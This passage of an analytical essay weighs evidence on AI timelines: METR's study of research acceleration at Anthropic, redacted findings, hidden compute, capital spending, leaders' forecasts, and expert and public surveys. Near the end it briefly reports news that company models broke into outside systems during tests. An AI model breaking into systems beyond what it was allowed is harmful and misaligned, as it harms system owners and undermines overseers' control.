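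Partly for this reason, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and problematic framing. In a note on its own survey of AI users, however, METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, since they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be intractable.

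What a productivity multiplier measures matters as much as its size. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay's author thought this very unlikely, but would have forecast much earlier dates if convinced of it. An employee who finishes a few coding tasks four times as fast could honestly report the same number.

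Other internal figures depend less on opinion. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic repeatedly gives new models the same task of speeding up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude also succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Nobody had audited these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. They also cover only parts of research, and making one program 52 times as fast saves little time if researchers spend most of theirs on other work.

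Anthropic has since tried to measure Claude's role across all of its AI research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes an index on which Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026 and took part in more than 90%. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 26% was, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

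### METR's study of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to take nearly all such figures on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed outside check. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, counts of code, staff surveys, and the company's own forecasts for future models. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies METR works with give it access and free use of their models.

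The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch AI*, a short reference page on the organisation, explains that Anthropic adapted the public method and added its own tests. This version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

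METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also allows for the chance that the index might be a poor measure of capability. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and most but not all of the staff on the project agreed with it.

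An acceleration of this size was surprising because improvements tend to get harder to find and progress has depended on increasing computing power. METR would therefore have expected a doubling to require a notable increase in some other input. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, it has sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues took from the study. Most of AI's contribution came from people working with it. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, but METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

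In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff using its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the 12-fold figure very little weight. The polls share the weaknesses of earlier surveys, and even a true 12-fold gain in productivity would not make progress 12 times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. The increase between the two polls may be more informative than either figure, if staff exaggerated by a similar factor both times.

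METR also checked whether a shortage of new algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottlenecks, but it has limited confidence in this result because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as new information arrived.

METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index has lagged behind the models' usefulness in practice, as it sometimes has. It may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, rather than messy ones, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been a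 quarter faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

METR's revised tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days for time horizons since 2023. If scores rising 1.9 times as fast mean that horizons also double 1.9 times as fast, the doubling time would fall to 69 days. By this rough conversion, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working year would take about 17 months instead of 32. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast would give 25 to 11 months. These estimates hold only if the index and the time horizon keep their past relation and the rate stays constant, but METR thinks there is a significant risk that the rate will rise further.

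### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that the report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted information, which some did.

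Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially valuable, and that publishing them could also help rivals go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

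This is a reasonable defence, but outsiders still see METR's conclusion with only part of the case for it. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so another competent team might have reached a somewhat different number. The most serious omission is the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic also redacted, to thezvi's regret, because whether progress will keep accelerating matters more to a forecast for 2028 than whether it has already doubled.

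The study also covers only one company, which volunteered. McCandlish says Anthropic started the process earlier in 2026 because it expected progress to keep accelerating. If progress at OpenAI or Google has not doubled, the industry average would be lower. This matters less for the date of the first superhuman AI researcher, since only the fastest company has to build one.

### Unreleased models and hidden compute

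thezvi describes how the trend looks with and without the internal models in METR's study. With public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at the old rate. With the internal models included, that explanation no longer works, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Some of these models will never be released to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that Anthropic disclosed one of them, Model 2, in August and had no plans to release it. A graph of public releases would therefore never include it.

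Unreleased models are not new, and METR's data include one from 2022. If the best internal model had always been four months ahead of the best public one, outsiders would see the correct rate of progress, four months late. They would misjudge the rate only if the lead changed. If the lead grew from two months to six over a year, the public would see eight months of internal progress in those twelve months and conclude that progress was a third slower than it was. A company could cause this by deciding to hold models back for safety reasons, and in that case a slowdown in public results would be a poor reason to move a forecast to a later date.

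Outsiders also have trouble estimating how much computation companies use. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

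An error like this makes compute-based forecasts give dates that are too late. Suppose outsiders believed that a model took 4 × 10^26 operations when it took 10^26. They would overestimate the computation needed for that level of ability by a factor of four. If their estimate for AGI were also four times too high, their date would be 1.8 years too late if affordable computation grew tenfold every three years, or about seven months too late if it grew tenfold every year.

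Kaplan also published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest phase of training. Lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure, gives the comparison with scores on Anthropic's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
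| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss hardly changed, because the gains came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below both reasoning models. A forecaster who tracked only the size of pretraining runs would have missed most of the 22-point gain.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed pretraining loss as a common speed limit for the industry, and Kaplan published this to argue that it would not work by itself. Anthropic has an interest in which limit the industry adopts. But METR, after seeing Anthropic's private data, had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the company's acceleration, so Kaplan's account has some outside support on this point.

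### Capital spending as an implicit forecast

Capital spending is an implicit forecast, because a company that spends billions on data centres is betting that people will pay for what they produce. It also puts more money at risk than a prediction made in an interview. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) puts Nvidia's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, customers are spending around $430 billion a year on Nvidia's data-centre products alone.

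Investors could make a good return on the forecast data-centre spending even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. If the equipment lasts five years and buyers want a 10% annual return, one year's purchases need to bring in about $114 billion a year after running costs, and five years of purchases at the same level need about $570 billion a year. Doubling that to cover buildings and power gives a little over $1 trillion, about 1% of the $100 trillion in annual revenue that the AI Futures Project used as a rough marker for AGI.

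Revenue has been growing fast enough to make the bet look sensible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 covered. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company has revenue of 90 and triples every year while another has 10 and grows tenfold, the total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd points out that the important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it makes up most of the total.

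There are three reasons to discount the spending further. The first is rivalry. Suppose a technology company sees only a 20% chance that AI will destroy its existing business, worth $2 trillion. It could rationally spend up to $400 billion to prevent that, even though it thinks there is an 80% chance the spending will prove unnecessary.

Circular financing can also make one decision look like several. For example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's products. The deal then appears as an investment, an order and a sale, which a careless forecaster might count as three separate signs of confidence. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the Bank of England considers AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

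Finally, some of the buyers may have few better uses for the money. A company whose older businesses produce far more cash than they can absorb may only need to expect a data centre to do better than buying back its own shares, which is not a demanding test. This objection was stronger when companies paid for construction out of profits, because a company that borrows to build isn't just looking for somewhere to put spare cash. According to the same Reuters report, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

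Spending on chips is more useful to forecasters as an input to a forecast than as evidence of what the buyers believe. Developers can use the chips to train models and run experiments even if those beliefs are wrong. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Forecasters who use compute-based models need this growth rate and a guess about how long investors will keep paying for it.

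### Leaders' predictions

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports that Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and its co-founder Jack Clark have predicted "powerful AI", their near-equivalent of AGI, by early 2027. The essay puts the chance of this at about 6%, but considers such systems more likely than not within ten years. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company says it is "making strong progress". A goal is weaker evidence than a prediction, since managers often set targets they expect to miss.

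One reason to distrust AI company leaders' forecasts is that they are raising capital from people who will pay more if they expect AGI soon. When METR's study appeared, Anthropic was weeks away from a planned share sale that KSL described as possibly the largest ever. Even sincere leaders may be unrepresentative, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found AI companies and stay in them.

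The case for listening to company leaders is that they see data nobody else sees, and outsiders who get access tend to move towards their view. thezvi makes this argument about METR, whose team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it looked at the data. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The people with private information were closer to the truth, but this is only one case, and it concerned the present speed of research. A leader can see that progress has doubled this year without knowing how much more progress AGI requires.

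Companies do not always gain by exaggerating. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

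The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. It also concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic may simply have been cautious about an uncertain number. But a high figure helps a company sell shares and can be inconvenient when it triggers a safety commitment, so a forecaster should check what kind of document a figure comes from before guessing the direction of the bias.

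Some leaders have also asked for a slowdown, which hype alone doesn't explain. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. In a later essay, which thezvi discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

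Amodei's call for a slowdown is stronger evidence if Anthropic stands to lose something by making it. Anthropic had earlier said, according to Tom's Hardware, that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Until they do, it gives up almost nothing by asking, and a warning that its product may be dangerously powerful can also work as advertising. But if rivals agreed, Anthropic would have to give up some of the growth its investors are paying for. The call is therefore moderate evidence that Amodei really expects rapid progress, and much weaker evidence that he is right.

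Company leaders' recent forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic, which suggests discounting them modestly rather than ignoring them. The discount should probably be larger for more distant years, because private data on the next model helps a lot in predicting the coming year but much less in predicting 2035. Companies' internal planning forecasts would be a better source than their leaders' public statements, since a company that misleads itself about its next model will waste computing power. METR has seen such forecasts at Anthropic, but the public has not.

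## Surveys and sentiment

Company leaders are few and have a financial stake in what others believe. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of people with less at stake, though most of them have never seen an unreleased model. Sentiment here means measured opinion. Structured surveys ask people for a date or a probability, while public polls and software that scores the tone of news and social media measure how people feel about AI. Inferring a date from those feelings requires added assumptions, and most of the obvious ones are poor.

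### The survey of AI authors

The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every *task*, and in 2116 for full automation of labour, which concerns every *occupation*.

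AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in a newer wave in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from that wave.

| Wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
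| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Full automation should come no later than HLMI, yet respondents in all four waves predicted it would come at least half a century later. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different people to each question, and in 2023 they received 1,714 answers to one and 774 to the other. Chance doesn't produce a gap that large in the same direction in four consecutive waves.

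Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and full-automation groups gave different dates. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also asked the full-automation group to date four particular jobs first, including surgeon and truck driver, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Starting from the hardest case probably pushes people's dates later. In the survey's preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work, or may have estimated when AI would be adopted, although the question was about when it would be feasible.

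Whatever the cause, a 69-year gap between forecasts for two near-synonyms means that neither date reliably shows what AI researchers believe. The 2047 figure also combines two sets of answers, 17 years apart, from people who named years and people who named probabilities. The researchers who ran the survey gave the two groups equal weight because they don't know which format is more accurate.

The answers to the two questions differ less in the early part of the distribution. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the median. Someone preparing for early arrival can therefore rely on the survey more than someone who wants a central date.

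Changes between waves are also more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and any bias from the wording should be similar each time. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and full automation by 66. The 2023 wave added four new venues to the original two, but authors from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the change in the sample doesn't explain that year's jump. (Between 2016 and 2022 the two dates moved in opposite directions, so even the trend deserves some caution.)

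The 2023 responses are also inconsistent about automated AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, points out that respondents gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, but a 25% chance of HLMI in the early 2030s. HLMI includes AI research, so the chance of automating AI research should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues had put the AI researcher question in the full-automation block, where all the answers run late. The 5% mostly reflects that placement, so it is weak evidence on its own that automated research is far off.

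### From answers to a median

The published date also depends on choices the analysts make after the survey. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) distinguishes two of them: which curve to fit to each person's three points, and how to combine the curves.

Suppose five people give HLMI chances of 70%, 60%, 50%, 5% and 5% by 2045. The middle person's 50% date is 2045, but the average of the five probabilities is only 38%, so an averaged curve reaches 50% later. AI Impacts averages, which gives people with very distant dates more influence than taking the middle answer would. The choice of curve to fit to each person's answers matters most for people who put most of their probability outside the range of the points they gave, since the curve's shape then determines how that probability is spread.

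The results also depend on who replies. About 15% of the people contacted took the survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to answer criticisms of the method, describes precautions such as keeping the invitation vague about the topic and paying respondents. It also reports that 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. A separate survey of AI researchers had a larger sample but a response rate of 4%.

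Some bias remains, but the part AI Impacts could measure is small. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than others. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would be about 34% of respondents, and correcting for that would make the average forecast about eight months earlier.

Who was invited to the survey could matter more. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But the AI Impacts researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Company insiders have tended to expect faster progress than outsiders, so this would make the dates too late, and the problem is growing.

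The answers are also old. All respondents in the newest wave replied before METR introduced its time-horizon measure, and long before the release of most of the models that have since led other people to change their forecasts. Grace herself recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates.

Forecasts pointing to the 2040s are not new. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 and found even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Those experts gave about the same dates as the 2024 respondents, though they had no large language models to look at. Their target was easier, however, so the similar dates hide some shift toward earlier forecasts.

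### What the expert panel forecasts

The monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more recent answers. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and also surveys members of the public and a group of superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues explain that most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

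The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

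Panel members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They also estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80%. For the timing, the experts' median answers gave a midpoint of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier midpoint of 2047.

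It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall probability by a given year, multiply by 0.8:

P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
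| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% point (2050) and the 75% point (2065), so linear interpolation gives an overall median of about 2057.

This figure is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. For example, one expert might give a 60% chance of AGI this century and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Two others might give 80% and 40%, and 95% and 90%. The median answers, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%, but the experts' own probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 32% and 86%, so their median is 32%. The institute could calculate the actual median by multiplying each person's two answers first. Until then, a range of several years either side of 2057 is sensible.

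The panel's date is hard to reconcile with the author survey. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a higher cost than HLMI does, so AGI should arrive earlier than HLMI. But the panel's date is about 15 years later, even though the panel answered 16 months after the authors did. Part of the difference may be that the authors had to assume no major disruption to science, and that the panel's AGI must be on sale and convince a majority of the panel. The rest presumably comes from who answered and how the analysts combined the answers.

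Looser definitions give much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. With so few respondents the 22% could easily be 14% or 30%, but no plausible sampling error turns those answers into a median of 2050. (Over half of the same researchers also thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which sits awkwardly with the dates.)

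Following the same people over time makes changes easier to interpret, because changes in membership can't account for them. In Waves 1 and 8, panel members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest given how sharply METR's measurements rose over the same nine months, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

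That slowness might be good judgement or inertia. METR published a result close to the panel's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed, which is one reason to suspect inertia. The AGI answers also predate METR's study of Anthropic by about six months, so a forecaster using them in December 2026 should expect the dates in the next answers to be somewhat earlier.

### The dispute over the scenario question

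The AGI question in Wave 8 is about what the panel will agree on rather than what will be true. This wording lets the institute eventually score the answers, but it caused problems when the panel's first report came out in November 2025.

That report included a question with three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The report stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum looked up the wording and found that the institute had asked what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

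*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the forum, works through the difference. If p is an expert's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it if it didn't, then the vote share the expert should expect is

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. An answer of 23% then implies that the expert gives "rapid" a probability of about 11%. If the expected shares are 80% and 5%, the same answer implies 24%. Recovering the experts' probabilities from the published figure would require knowing how each expected the other members to answer. Some people probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability, as one superforecaster on the panel later admitted doing, so the 23%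 mixes answers to different questions.

Critics also objected that the report had dropped the words "best match", and that the slow scenario was already ambitious, since it has AI doing half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. A respondent who expected much less had no option below "slow", and might have taken the scenario as a hint about what counts as slow.

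Murphy and colleagues corrected the report within weeks. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The team defended the format because a forecast of a vote in 2030 can be scored, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". A commenter on the post added that asking what other people will say is a common way to get franker answers. Both are fair points, but they support asking for the vote share *as well as* the probability. The error affected only one of the report's 18 questions, but it was the one people most wanted to quote.

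The AGI question in Wave 8 is better in this respect because it asks for the probability of a majority vote, but it can still produce a date later than the one when experts expect AGI. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to argue about it until 2050, should answer 2050.

### Group differences and reasons

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used the same three scenarios and did ask for probabilities. It compared the forecasts of academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which is high for a profession with a reputation for doubting AI.

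Opinions differed much more within each group than between groups. Which economist a forecaster consults therefore matters more than whether they consult economists or AI company staff. A panel drawn from a single profession would have captured nearly all of the range of opinion.

Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts under each scenario, which let them separate disagreement about how likely the scenarios are from disagreement about their economic effects. Someone's overall growth forecast is roughly the average of the growth they expect in each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and both give rapid progress a 20% chance. If one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other 9%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.4%, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is. Karger and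 colleagues found that most disagreement about the long-run economy came from differing views of the scenarios' economic effects.

Economic forecasts are an unreliable guide to when people expect very capable AI. The median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, only a little above the usual projections. Economists forecast growth of just 3.5% even if the rapid scenario happens, so their growth figures look ordinary partly because they expect very capable AI to change the economy slowly.

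Interviews can provide the reasons behind survey answers, which a median does not show. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of leading AI companies. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how long this would take and whether it would lead to explosive growth, with academics more sceptical than company researchers.

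That divide can coexist with the small group differences in the Chicago study because Karger and colleagues asked mainly about capabilities by 2030 and economic effects, while the interviews focused on what happens after AI automates research. There is much less evidence on that question to bring people into agreement. The interview sample is small and far from random, so "17 out of 25" is not a reliable estimate for the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and asked some participants to recommend others.

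The interviews are more useful for spotting shared evidence. In four of them, researchers named growth in the length of tasks AI can do as the measure to watch. A forecaster who already uses METR's task-length trend shouldn't count those four opinions as independent support for it. Readers can't check most surveys for this overlap, because they record the date each respondent predicts but not the reasoning behind it.

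Many participants also expected companies to keep their most capable research models to themselves, mainly because they want to stay ahead of rivals and computing power is scarce. If the participants are right, surveys of published authors will lag further behind, since most authors will be judging progress from models that are no longer the best.

### Scoring the tone of text

The simplest way to score tone is to count words. Software looks up each word in a list and computes something like

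tone = (positive words − negative words) / total words.

Counting positive and negative words from a standard list takes little work and is transparent, but it misclassifies words that have a different meaning in a specialised field. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, found that almost three-quarters of the "negative" words that a standard list picked out in company reports, such as "liability" and "tax", aren't negative in finance. Newer approaches are to train a classifier on a few thousand texts labelled by people, or to give a language model written instructions for labelling. These handle context better, but somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

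Sentiment analysis is poorly suited to forecasting AI timelines because it measures whether a text is favourable, not when its author expects anything to happen. "AI will cure cancer by 2028" and "AI will wipe us out by 2028" would get opposite scores, yet they imply similar dates. A negative score could equally mean that the author thinks AI is dangerously powerful or that it is an overpriced disappointment. To provide evidence about timelines, the software would have to sort texts by the arrival dates they imply, regardless of tone.

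Counting articles would count the same evidence many times. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a Spanish-language news story from November 2026, reports that researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2047. That figure comes from an October 2023 survey, and AI Impacts had already published a later wave, which gave 2042, when the story appeared. Software that tracks dates in the news would record 2047 as a new forecast, slightly later than the 2042 one.

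The best tests of whether sentiment has predictive value come from finance, where outcomes arrive daily, and nobody can run an equivalent test on AGI. Paul Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* (2007) scored the tone of a *Wall Street Journal* column on the stock market. Unusual pessimism predicted that share prices would fall in the short run and then recover. The column's tone therefore helped predict how investors would behave for a few days, but not what the companies were worth.

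### What mood can forecast

Public sentiment is a poor guide to when AI capabilities will arrive, though a common defence of it is that it forecasts adoption and political reaction better. In LEAP's Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, against 57.5% of experts. The public also expected slower progress, with a median date of 2037 for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The gloomiest group therefore gave the latest date, so public alarm about AI did not mean that the public thought AGI was near.

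Public sentiment and AI capability have also moved in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that public trust declined while the top score on a leading coding test rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year.

The evidence on whether public sentiment affects AI adoption is mixed. According to a summary of the same Stanford report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. If sentiment controlled adoption, falling trust should have slowed this growth. Across countries, adoption rises with income per head. The United States is an exception, ranking 24th at 28.3% despite its wealth and its AI companies. A wary public could be part of the reason, but a single country isn't enough to separate the effect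 of sentiment from other national differences, and income looks like the better predictor.

Polls are most useful for forecasting political reaction, because they measure what voters want, which is one of the things politicians respond to. Karger and colleagues found that the public supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income as well as retraining, while only 14% of economists favour a job guarantee. That finding is useful for forecasting AI policy, whether or not it helps predict when AI advances will happen.

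The timing of changes in sentiment is less helpful, because mood mostly follows events. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, describes fears of catastrophe reaching the wider public after OpenAI and other companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Company leaders called for a slowdown soon afterwards, but they may have been responding to the public alarm or to the incidents themselves. Public attention is also hard to predict. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions that forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025 but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

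Single polls need the same care with wording as expert surveys. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of this. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a second-hand account of what is probably the same poll, gives a breakdown: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. "Two-thirds see a risk" and "about one in six think it almost certain" are both accurate summaries, but they would suggest very different politics. Polls also differ on the general mood. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17% of American adults expected AI to be good for the country over 20 years, far below LEAP's 42% a year later. Trust was falling between the two surveys, so the difference probably comes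 from the samples and the questions.

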